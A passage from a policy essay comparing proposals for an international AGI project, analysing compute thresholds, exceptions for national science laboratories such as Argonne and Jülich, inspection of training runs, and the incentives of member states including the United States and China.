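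Satellites posed a milder version of this problem, because the same satellite could relay a television programme or a telephone call. The FCC had to regulate how people used the equipment. Its task was easier than AI inspectors' would be, because forbidden calls had to pass through public telephone networks, which a few companies ran and governments already supervised. A forbidden training run could take place entirely inside one building, and from outside its electricity use might look much like that of a permitted run.

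Chips are still much easier to track than weights. They are expensive physical objects, and each can do a limited amount of work in an hour. Inspectors could compare the total hours a cluster ran with the hours its declared projects needed, roughly as they now account for uranium. A country with a secret military programme might report the total computing time it used without revealing the purpose, as paragraph 14 requires for submarine fuel. But inspectors could not tell from the total what the programme had trained, and a model trained in secret could later run on civilian machines.

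### What still applies

The military exceptions are the most dependable precedent. Intelsat, Euratom and the IAEA all left some military activity outside their rules, and CERN avoided military work entirely. Governments have even more reason to insist on such exceptions with AI, because a foreign inspector who saw a secret model might be able to steal a copy. The British reactor case shows that a court or government may read "military" more broadly than outsiders expect.

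Intelsat's history also shows that a treaty can do little when its strongest member loses interest. The United States had 60.1% of the votes in the original organisation and argued for a single network. The 1971 agreement capped the American share at 40%, and large American companies later wanted services that Intelsat did not offer. American leaders then used an old domestic law to allow competition. A joint AI project that depended on American chips, companies or laboratories would face the same risk, and giving the United States a larger vote would only partly reduce it.

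None of these organisations combined a monopoly on development with a ban that also bound outsiders. Intelsat's rules applied only to its members, and the Soviet Union launched a rival network. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, was closer to a joint AI project because an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. The precedents are therefore much better evidence of how exceptions work than of whether a full monopoly could work.

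Intelsat's practice of reviewing rivals one at a time may be the easiest mistake to repeat. National projects to customise models for chemistry, biology and software could each look harmless, but together they might give a country most of what it needed to build a frontier model outside the joint project. Intelsat could hope to win back lost traffic with a better service, but a joint project could not recall a model that others had already copied.

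## Where a joint project's exclusive rights would stop

A joint project that could not recall copied models would depend heavily on the boundary rule, which decides which models its members could train at home. The published proposals differ widely on this rule. One would let a national laboratory train a climate model of almost any size, while under another the laboratory might need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

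### The rules on paper

Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the oldest of the rules compared here. The philosopher William MacAskill has since written two more. One is part of the draft treaty for his "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), and the other, much narrower, is in Forethought's note on differential AI development. The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets out a test for what he calls "Tool AI" in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. The most detailed text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

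Aguirre and the institute would bar everyone, including a joint project, from building the most dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions later. But their rules, like the others, face the problem of stopping dangerous AI without stopping useful science.

| Proposal | What it reserves or bans | What it leaves free |
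|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Training runs above 10^24 operations | Narrow models |
| Forethought, draft treaty | Runs above 10^27 without the project's approval | Everything smaller |
| Forethought, narrower rule | Very large runs that also aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce technology such as engineered pathogens | All other AI |
| Keep The Future Human | AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once | AI with one or two of these features, with more controls on the second group |
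| Scher and colleagues | Runs above 10^24, retraining of older models above 10^23, and some research | Runs below 10^22 and applied science |

The 2023 proposal is slightly inconsistent, because it welcomes narrow models but makes no exception to its limit for large narrow models. A footnote describes two thresholds, a lower one for national oversight and a higher one above which governments would prohibit training runs "by default". That wording would leave room to license a large scientific model, although the footnote doesn't give separate figures for the two thresholds.

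The enforcement plan also suits companies better than national laboratories. Member states would order cloud providers to block large runs, because almost all AI companies use them. National laboratories have their own supercomputers, so each government would have to police its own laboratories and trust the other members to do the same.

MacAskill's treaty text is less strict than his summary of it, in which members ban all frontier training outside the project. Under the text, a member may train a model with more than 10^27 operations if the project approves and can verify that the model will not be able to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". A government could use this licensing system to train a very large scientific model. Countries outside the project would face the same limit if they wanted to keep trading in AI products with its members.

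Scher and colleagues would involve inspectors much earlier. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 operations would have to report it beforehand, open the training code and data to review, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. The head of the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work that seems safe, even for runs above 10^24 operations. The United States and China could each veto an exception, so either could block the other's climate models.

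The draft makes allowances for military and intelligence computers, so sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. But it doesn't clearly extend these allowances to the inspectors who approve training runs. Since American law keeps most Chinese citizens out of the non-public parts of the weapons laboratories, Livermore would need an exception or a change in the law before it could train even a medium-sized model in those areas.

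### What a national machine could train

To work out the training compute of a run, multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the time in seconds. Suppose a laboratory uses 10,000 chips for 90 days, each rated at 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, and gets 35% of the rated speed:

10,000 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations

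The number of chips matches Equinox at Argonne. The assumed speed is about right for Nvidia's B200 chip in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. With the older H100, which Scher and colleagues rate at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, the same run would reach about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. The assumed 35% is fairly cautious. Scher and colleagues use 50% in an example, which they call realistic but optimistic.

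With 100,000 of the faster chips, a run would pass 10^26 operations in about 15 days. Argonne plans a machine of that size, Solstice, for 2027. In July, Smith (2026) reported in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* that the laboratory was still asking companies for input on a 100,000-GPU facility, which private investors would largely finance. If that facility is meant to house Solstice, the 2027 date looks optimistic.

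The next table shows how long a run using a whole machine would take to reach different limits. It uses the assumptions above for the American machines and 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each of JUPITER's chips. The speed used for the Chinese chips in Zhengzhou, a quarter of the B200's, is only a guess.

| Machine | Chips | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox, United States | 10,000 | 1.5 days | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
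| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| Zhengzhou cluster, China | 60,000 | 1 day | 10 days | 3 months | 2.7 years |
| Solstice, United States (planned) | 100,000 | 3.5 hours | 1.5 days | 15 days | 5 months |

A team with 1% of Solstice would pass 10^24 operations in about two weeks, so the limit in the 2023 proposal would affect fairly ordinary research. The 10^27 limit would hardly affect laboratories, because they rarely give one team a whole machine for months. Only Solstice could reach it in under two years, and only if Argonne turned away nearly all its other users for five months.

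The higher limit may not affect many companies either. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw language model into a useful assistant.

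The 90-day run on 10,000 chips is therefore about the size of a run that can produce a leading commercial model. Argonne might still be unable to build one, because it lacks Anthropic's methods, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than most of its rivals. But methods spread and improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years and 10^24 in a little over four.

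"Most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, suspects that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10^26, and assumes 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0. He guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for the model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January. These outsider's estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of several. If they are roughly right, a company could have trained every Claude model released so far without asking MacAskill's project for permission.

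So 10^27 is too high for a monopoly on frontier models, at least for now. MacAskill allows for this, because his project could change the limit as algorithms improve. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers begin at 10^25, a much lower threshold with a different purpose. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks a threshold of 10^26 would miss some capable models.

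A threshold for oversight can be fairly low, because a company that crosses it only faces more paperwork and scrutiny. A ban at 10^25 FLOP would be much more disruptive. It would prohibit a two-week training run on the whole of Equinox, whether the model wrote software or predicted rainfall. Large scientific models could exceed the compute limits that would protect a monopoly today.

A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. MacAskill thinks fairly intense oversight is feasible because very large runs are so expensive that only a handful of organisations could attempt them. With a limit of 10^25, that oversight would also have to cover several national laboratories and supercomputing centres, and probably many more companies.

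### Chip design, enzymes and fusion

Rules about purpose are meant to avoid this problem by leaving harmless projects alone whatever their size. Three of the projects that the Department of Energy chose in October make good test cases. The announcement doesn't give their training compute, but all three should need far less than 10^27.

AXESS, led by the Fermilab particle physics laboratory, will use AI to design microchips quickly for space, high radiation and extreme cold. Under MacAskill's narrower rule, AI that can automate chip design is especially worrying because better chips speed up AI research. AXESS aims to automate some chip design, and it falls outside the rule only because its training runs will be too small. This is probably the right result, since an international AI monopoly has no good reason to take over the design of radiation-proof electronics. But a small model that designed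 excellent AI chips would also fall outside the rule.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research on faster or more efficient AI chips and on better ways to manufacture them. It defines AI chips as those designed mainly for AI calculations, so a radiation-proof sensor chip would normally fall outside the definition. The software that designs the sensor chip is harder to classify, because a tool that turns a written specification into a finished layout might also work for an AI chip. The treaty's research division would have to decide whether to leave such software alone, monitor it or prohibit it. Fermilab might have to wait for that decision before publishing its tools.

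Enzyme design has a similar problem with more serious consequences. The University of Washington will build tools that predict and design working enzymes, which have many uses in medicine and industry. The purpose is harmless, and the project could probably go ahead under any of the rules. But some poisons, including ricin, are enzymes, and a general method for designing proteins may also help someone make a more dangerous poison. Nobody can tell from the description in a grant application how people will later use the model.

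The size condition in MacAskill's rule is particularly unsuitable for biological models, which can be useful at a tiny fraction of 10^27 operations. A group could train one to help design a pathogen without breaking the project's monopoly, although laws against biological weapons would still apply. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues has the same gap, because it restricts only research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. To control dangerous biological models, a project would need a separate rule based on their training data and capabilities, with a very low minimum size or none.

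The fusion project is the easiest of the three to approve. Nothing about the digital twin of SPARC suggests AI research or a weapon. Scher and colleagues would begin to monitor training runs at 10^22 operations, and the small fusion surrogate described earlier would need about a hundred million times less compute than that. Even a much larger surrogate would need no approval.

A national laboratory's computers would still be under inspection. The institute's draft covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips and lists "every supercomputer" as an example. Because a large simulation can look much like AI training from outside, inspectors would need to check what the machines were running. They could watch the machines with cameras, measure their power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match.

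The draft's one technical solution is to restrict the numerical precision of the chips. A machine restricted to the high precision that simulations need could still run them well but would be very slow at AI training. That might work well for a weapons laboratory that only wanted to run simulations, but it would not suit the SPARC team, which also wants to train surrogate models on the results.

Aguirre's test is stricter about what the finished system does. A digital twin that helps engineers plan an experiment is highly capable but narrow, and people make the decisions. If the AI also controlled the plasma, it would have to act before anyone could approve its choices. Aguirre would then require a guarantee that includes a probability of failure and a justification for that number. A fusion company should want such a guarantee anyway, but the requirement has little to do with a monopoly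 on frontier AI.

### When a laboratory retrains a company's model

The hardest case comes from Gil's plan to customise frontier models for science. Suppose a laboratory gets the weights of a company's model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and trains the model further on 100 billion tokens of chemistry. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, which Equinox could do in a little over two hours.

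The 2023 proposal doesn't specify whether the company's original training counts toward the limit of 10^24 operations when a laboratory retrains a model. If only the new run counts, a laboratory could improve the best existing model with up to 10^24 operations, which is far too permissive. If the original training counts too, a laboratory couldn't retrain a model already above the limit at all, even to make harmless adjustments such as teaching it the vocabulary of fusion engineers.

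Scher and colleagues deal with this better. They treat any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training and limit it to 10^23 operations. The chemistry run would fall below the limit but would need the inspectors' approval. With ten times as much text, it would take 6 × 10^23 operations and be illegal. The additional training behind Intern-S1 would also be illegal. They chose a low limit because many powerful models are already public and nobody can recall them, but governments can still prevent large changes to them.

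MacAskill's draft treaty would almost certainly allow the chemistry run, since the run adds so little to the total. His narrower rule would allow it too, but that rule also depends on what the laboratory is trying to do, which is difficult to determine. The agents on the American platform are supposed to train surrogate models, and training models is machine-learning engineering, one of the abilities the rule would reserve for the project. A model that became much better at this would help both fusion scientists and AI researchers.

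MacAskill describes two ways to apply his rule. In the first, a company needs permission for a large training run and must agree not to try to improve the automation of AI research. In the second, nobody needs permission, but producing a large model that improves this automation is illegal. He calls the first more restrictive and the second riskier. If a laboratory set out to improve a model's chemistry and unexpectedly got a better AI researcher, it would have kept its promise under the first version but broken the law under the second.

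A reader of Forethought's note asked how anyone would draw a clear line around AI that can do AI research. MacAskill answers in the note that the law forbids financial fraud without listing every form of it, and that regular tests during training would catch most violations. The comparison is reasonable for a company that plainly intends to cheat, but less convincing for honest laboratories, because courts have settled many disputed fraud cases and a new AI project would have no such precedents.

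Whether the retrained model passes Aguirre's test depends on how the laboratory uses it. If scientists ask it questions and do the experiments themselves, it is general and capable but not very autonomous, and he would allow it with considerable care. If it plans and runs experiments for weeks on its own, it may combine generality, capability and autonomy, which he wants to keep apart. The weights could be identical in both cases, so an inspector who looked only at the training run would miss the difference, and the laboratory could switch between the two uses by changing ordinary software.

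Aguirre still supports a national investment in AI for science, run jointly by DOE, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. He also accepts systems that combine many components, as long as people can monitor them and no single component is close to AGI. The Genesis Mission resembles the investment he supports quite closely, but its platform fits his conditions for combined systems less well because it relies on frontier models to coordinate the other components.

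| Rule | Chip design (AXESS) | Enzyme design | Fusion twin | Retraining a general model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Allowed below 10^24 | Allowed below 10^24 | Allowed below 10^24 | Unclear | Permits too little large-scale science |
| Forethought, draft treaty | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Almost certainly allowed | Permits too much, including most current frontier models |
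| Forethought, narrower rule | Allowed because of its size | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless very large and aimed at AI research | Permits small but dangerous models |
| Keep The Future Human | Allowed if people stay in control | Allowed if people stay in control | Allowed, with guarantees if AI controls the plasma | Depends on how autonomous it is | Hard to enforce during training |
| Scher and colleagues | Probably allowed | Allowed, with approval above 10^22 | Allowed on an inspected machine | Approval above 10^22, banned above 10^23 | Permits too little general AI, even for science |

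The entries for AXESS and the enzyme project are judgements based on short public descriptions, and could change if either team trained a much larger model than expected.

Another gap in all the compute limits is that they count training but not use. A laboratory could buy access to a company's model and run thousands of copies to develop better training methods, without training anything itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be harder to monitor, though they would also ban such research directly, whether people or AI carried it out. In August 2025 they judged that existing AI was not obviously good enough at research for this to matter much. That judgement now looks weaker. By December 2026, according to IT之家, McCandlish expected progress to accelerate as AI took over more of the work on algorithms, even without much larger training runs.

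### Measuring the model instead

If compute is a poor guide to ability, a project could try to measure the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that companies use pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text before its developers train it for particular tasks. A lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan describes the idea as a set of common limits. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models.

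Pachocki proposed a limit on text loss for companies that want to slow themselves down, but as a boundary rule for a joint project it would have the advantage of needing no exemption for science. Most surrogates don't predict text, and neither do climate models, however large, so the limit wouldn't restrict them. Intern-S1 and AuroraGPT are language models, and the rule could treat them like any other general-purpose model.

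Kaplan sees two drawbacks, however. Loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they learn by trial and error to solve science problems and write code. The laboratory in the chemistry example could use this training to make its model much better at research while hardly changing how well it predicts ordinary text. Different companies would also have to use the same test texts and scoring method for their numbers to be comparable.

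The best available rule would probably apply to models that work with language or computer code, count all their training, including the original developer's, and require regular tests of their ability to do AI research. Dangerous biology would have its own rule. This approach would exempt the SPARC twin and most climate models but cover a laboratory that turned a company's chatbot into an AI researcher.

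It would also cover some of the models that governments most want to build for themselves. Intern-S1 would certainly be subject to the tests, and so would DOE's open model, Genesis-Science-1, if it works with language or code. Neither is necessarily dangerous, and both might pass. But their governments would have to let an international body examine them and accept any decision it made to stop the next version.

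## What a national exception would do to a joint project

A government that did not want an international body to decide what happens to its next scientific model would probably ask for a national exception before joining. The published designs hardly discuss national laboratories, so any account of the exception's effects relies mostly on reasoning. Those effects seem to depend less on how many programmes are exempt than on whether the programmes remain scientific or grow into general-purpose AI that could replace the project's own.

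### Staying or leaving

A strong national programme can weaken a state's commitment to the joint project because it raises the state's fallback, meaning what the state could have on its own. Suppose a state stays as long as the project's benefit minus the state's contribution is greater than its fallback. With invented numbers, if the benefit is 10 and the contribution is 3, membership is worth 7, so a state with a fallback of 4 stays and a state with a fallback of 8 leaves.

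Not every programme does this, though. Suppose 3 of the second state's 8 points come from domain AI, such as fusion surrogates and climate models. If membership means giving these up, membership is worth 7 and leaving is worth 8, so the state leaves. If an exception lets it keep them, membership is worth 10 and it stays. Under the exception, better climate models would not change the decision, because the state has them whether it stays or leaves.

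A general-purpose model could change this. While a member can use the project's models, a weaker one of its own adds little, perhaps half a point. Outside the project, the same model would replace much of what the state had lost and might be worth 3 points.

| What a member may keep | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 8 | Leaves |
| Domain AI | 10 | 8 | Stays |
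| Domain AI and a general-purpose model | 10.5 | 11 | Leaves |

Real governments don't decide like this, and a project that did the laboratories' science equally well would make up for the loss in the first row. A project can also make a country's fallback worse. Forethought's draft treaty lets members buy the best chips and excludes countries that break the limits from AI trade. That would put real pressure on Germany or Japan, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

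A good fallback can also strengthen a member's position in a joint project. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that allies could get a proper place in an American-led project if they had a credible alternative to it. The possibility of their withdrawal would then keep the project acceptable to most of them. He considers an allied project without the United States a distant second best, partly because East Asian allies depend on American defence. Even so, a national programme that weakens a small member's commitment to the joint project may also be the reason other members listen to it.

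*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines whether two rivals in a race should join an agreement or keep racing. Joining can make sense even for a leader with an 80% chance of winning, depending on how much it values victory and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agreement is worth 1 to the leader, victory is worth 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe is worth 0. If racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, it is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.96, so the leader should join. If the leader's chance of winning rises to 90%, racing is worth 1.08 and it should stay out.

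The paper suggests that the weaker side could offer concessions. An exception for national laboratories would be one, but it could backfire if the leader used those laboratories to get further ahead.

### Where the laboratories would get their models

Forethought's project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and would own the models they built. The American laboratories already depend on these companies for general-purpose models. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* called for giving researchers more access to private computing, models and data. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that large teams needed a private-sector partner to apply for Genesis money in March 2026. An exception that covered only the laboratories' own models would leave them without much of what they use.

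MAESTRO, for example, is a project led by the University of California, Irvine, that received one of the awards the Department of Energy announced in October. It will use several cooperating agents to map and manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy. The agents presumably need a general-purpose model. If a joint project absorbed that model's supplier, the MAESTRO team could use the joint project's models over a network, keep a frozen copy of an older model, or use one trained by its own government.

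| Arrangement | Main advantage for a laboratory | Main drawback for a laboratory | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the project's models | The most capable models | Others can restrict the service | Keeps the weights under its control |
| Frozen copies of old models | Works offline and does not change | Falls further behind every month | Has more copies to protect |
| Own training | Full national control | Very expensive | May face a new rival |

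*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar choice for "bridge powers", countries that have substantial AI talent and resources but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. A country that imports foreign models risks "dependency", because the supplier could copy its data, reduce the service or hold back the best models. A country that avoids foreign models risks "weakness". The memo proposes that these countries build frontier models together.

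Access to a joint project would bring some of the same dependency, even for the United States. Under Forethought's rules, deploying a model would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52%, could not release one to its own laboratories on its own. The leaders of all nine founding members would also have kill switches for the data centres. It is unclear from the note whether one country could use them alone. If it could, a trade dispute might interrupt a geothermal project in California.

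The best reply is that the treaty could guarantee access for science. Companies are not perfectly reliable suppliers either. According to ExoBrain (2026), the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if the company did not allow unrestricted military use of Claude.

Frozen copies would suit weapons laboratories best, since American law would stop them from sending warhead data to a computer that foreigners helped to run. MAESTRO might also work for a few years with an older model, provided its data on rocks and water kept improving. A team that relied on agents to write its software would need a newer model sooner. But a thief could steal any copy, or a government could secretly retrain it. The project could reduce these risks by releasing only models that were well behind its best.

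Training its own model looks like the least attractive option for a national laboratory. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion by 2028. They caution that their projection method may be unreliable. Even at a fraction of the price, a laboratory that wanted to help geothermal engineers would be paying for a whole frontier programme, and its government would then have the general-purpose model that makes leaving the joint project attractive.

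A sensible treaty would probably give national laboratories access to the joint project's AI for open work and old copies of it for classified work, and let them train their own domain-specific AI.

### Chips, power and staff

A single laboratory can own a large share of the world's AI computing. Abecassis and colleagues count computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together. Argonne's Solstice will equal about 227,000 H100s if its planned 100,000 chips are as fast as Nvidia's B200. The count is more than a year old and has probably missed many clusters. Even so, an exception for Argonne could cover more computing power than several American allies would bring to the project.

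The project's own needs could be much larger. Forethought wants it to fund training runs perhaps three to ten times bigger than companies would otherwise attempt. In 2024, Belfield thought a run of 10^29 operations was possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power. The Department of Energy's supercomputers would need about 230 megawatts, less than a twentieth of that power.

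Competition for computing resources would therefore threaten laboratories more than the project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that an American government project might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct scarce supplies to national defence. The project could take the computing resources that outside frontier training needs, which would in effect ban it. Lawyers dispute whether the Act goes that far. If a joint project had similar priority, a climate laboratory might be allowed to train a model but have no chips to train it on. Members could prevent this by reserving a fixed share of chips or machine time for science.

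They could not reserve researchers so easily. Few people know how to train very large models, and both the laboratories and the project need them. Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about recruitment because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who left long ago for American companies. A project that could pay enough to bring them back could also hire away the best people from Jülich or Argonne.

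Shared appointments would help, although they would make secrets harder to keep.

### When a scientific computer trains something else

A government with a broad exception could secretly switch a machine such as Solstice from science to general-purpose training. This is the most serious objection to the exception, because the other members would have to trust a government that had both the machine and a reason to misuse it. They might then prepare secret programmes of their own, which would restart the race the project was meant to end.

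Reports of total computing use are the best safeguard against a laboratory using the exception for a very large training run. Such a run would take most of Solstice for months, and the scientists who lost their time on the machine would notice. The reports would work much less well against retraining a frozen copy of a model, which could take only hours. The project should therefore worry more about which models a laboratory holds than about how many chips it has.

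Full absorption would not remove the danger either. Governments would still need supercomputers for weather forecasts and weapons simulations unless the project took those over too. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. A participant in an online discussion of it expected both governments to be able to build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders would have. An exception would make such a project easier to hide among legitimate work, but it would also give the government a reason to declare machines it might otherwise conceal.

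### What staff take with them

A scientist who spends two years at the project and returns to Livermore takes its methods with her, even if she never handles the weights. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier AI relies mainly on trade secrets rather than patents, because the leading companies avoid revealing how they work. Forethought's proposal to encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members would not protect an idea for a better training method.

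Wider membership makes this worse. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that an international project could keep its work secure if it drew staff from nearly 200 countries. Belfield ranks an allied project as less secure than a national one but more secure than a private one. If that ranking is right, moving frontier work from companies into the project might improve security even if some knowledge leaked to the laboratories.

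Members could require security clearances and a waiting period before staff moved to sensitive work at home. This would slow the science, since the laboratories most need the people who understand both frontier models and fusion. Members could instead publish much more of the research. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, an advocate of restrictions conceded that keeping American AI knowledge from foreign powers would encourage them to invest more in their own research. Publishing methods would reduce that incentive, but it would also help anyone building a secret rival.

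A reasonable compromise would be to share methods that apply mainly to science and restrict those that greatly improve general-purpose models. Some methods fit both descriptions, so staff would still need clear rules about what they could discuss.

### Countries with no programme

A country without national laboratories gains nothing from an exception for them. With a fallback of 1 in the invented example, such a country would stay in the project even if its contribution rose from 3 to 8, so richer members could ask it to pay more or accept less. Those members would have their own scientific AI as well as the project's.

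*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* describes how the Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar inequality by offering countries without nuclear weapons access to nuclear power. Forethought's proposal would set aside 10% of the project's equity for all countries in good standing, half of it in equal shares and half by population. With about 190 countries, the equal half would give each of them less than 0.03%. That might be worth a lot of money if the project became extremely profitable, but it would not train any scientists.

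Access to results would be more useful. A member that kept its laboratories outside the project could publish its crop and climate models, offer computing time to foreign teams and help them adapt the models to local data. A drought model trained mainly on data from American farms might work badly in Kenya until someone retrained it on Kenyan measurements. Governments would hold back weapons work and some commercial data, but that would matter little to a country without a supercomputer.

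If the exempt countries shared nothing, poorer members would have good reason to object to an exception of any kind.

### China inside or outside

Forethought would not make China a founding member, because it assumes the United States would refuse, but it would encourage China to join later. It would leave Taiwan out of the founding group, despite Taiwan's importance in chipmaking, to make China more likely to join.

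A national exception might make China more willing to join. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control. A consortium might expose sensitive research, limit military development and reduce the Communist Party's power. He argues that inspections cannot solve this if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. Letting China keep ScienceOne and the computers in Zhengzhou would remove part of the objection, but probably not the concern about military development.

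An exception for "scientific AI" could also cover Shanghai AI Laboratory's work towards AGI, the programme the other members would most want to restrict. The United States could hardly ask China to give up that work while keeping its own plan to customise frontier models. An exception narrow enough to make China's membership useful would therefore have to restrict the Genesis Mission as well.

Some Americans would rather keep China out. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese government, which could use powerful AI for repression and military advantage. It argues that access to chips is the most important factor in staying ahead. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this policy. The concern about repression is still serious, and a project that included China would have to decide what the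 Chinese police could use its models for.

If China stayed outside the project, American laboratories would have their best excuse for a broad exception, because their main competitor would have accepted no limits and the project would still be racing against it. Bostrom expects rivals might continue their own programmes even if they owned a large stake in the leading American company, although he thinks a share of the profits could make those programmes smaller or less urgent. The same is probably true of a country that gets cheap access to the project's models but no control over them.

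### Why keep anything national?

Governments may refuse to join without an exception, and a monopoly that leaves out the United States or China would achieve very little. Germany, Britain and Japan have kept their own scientific AI programmes while sharing computers with others, so even friendly governments would probably demand one.

There is also a strong scientific reason for a national exception. The October awards include work on extracting rare-earth elements and correcting errors in quantum computers, and neither has any obvious need for international control. A chemist who needs a small model within days should not have to wait for a vote, and if the laboratories depended entirely on the project, any pause in its work could stop theirs too.

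Forethought considers some AI worth having even in an adversary's hands, such as a system that finds agreements that benefit both sides. This is a good reason to exempt much more than basic science.

The argument about power is harder to judge. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could determine what happened next in the world. It might hand power back to others, but only if it chose to. Members who had kept their own laboratories would at least have scientists who could question what the project told them, and computers they could use to start again if it broke its promises.

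However, domain AI would be a weak check on such a project. A government with an excellent surrogate model for fusion could not compete with an institution that controlled superintelligence. A national general-purpose model would be a better check, but the monopoly is meant to prevent such models. An exception could even concentrate power further, because the United States would have a majority of the votes and the largest programme outside the project.

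An exception would therefore probably do more for science and membership than for the balance of power. Forethought's rule that major decisions need two-thirds of the votes would protect smaller members more directly.

### Absorption, a broad exception or a conditional one

Under full absorption, the project would take over the laboratories' AI programmes. A broad exception would exempt any work a government called scientific or military. A conditional exception would leave declared programmes under national control as long as they followed agreed terms.

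| | Full absorption | Broad exception | Conditional exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will powerful states join? | Probably not | Most likely | Possibly |
| Does science continue? | Only as well as the project manages it | Yes, if chips are available | Yes, with some delays |
| Risk of a rival general-purpose programme | Low among members, high if a major state stays out | High | Moderate |
| Countries without laboratories | Depend on the project for everything | Gain little | Gain if the terms require sharing |
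| Where power ends up | In the project | With the strongest members | Divided, though unevenly |

Absorbing all of the laboratories' AI work into the project makes sense mainly for people who think almost any advanced AI outside it could be catastrophic. But Scher and colleagues, who take the danger of losing control of AI most seriously, would stop the dangerous work everywhere and let laboratories continue the rest. International ownership doesn't make a model safe if nobody knows how to build it safely. Their position therefore gives little support to absorbing climate science.

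A broad exception has the opposite weakness. It would attract members by letting them keep the programmes most likely to make them leave.

A conditional exception looks best, though no government has tested one. Forethought's approval rule for very large training runs is already a limited form of it. The terms might require national laboratories to report their total computing use, get approval before training or substantially retraining a general-purpose model, and publish most civilian results. The exception could also expire after a few years unless members renewed it, since a harmless programme might become harmful as methods improved.

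The project would need some way to punish violations, and control over its best models might be enough. A laboratory that used them every day would lose a great deal if the project cut it off. The project would have to act before the violating government trained an equally good model, since that government would then no longer lose much. Punishing the United States would also require the support of American politicians, because the chips and at least half of the project's data centres would be on American soil or under American influence.
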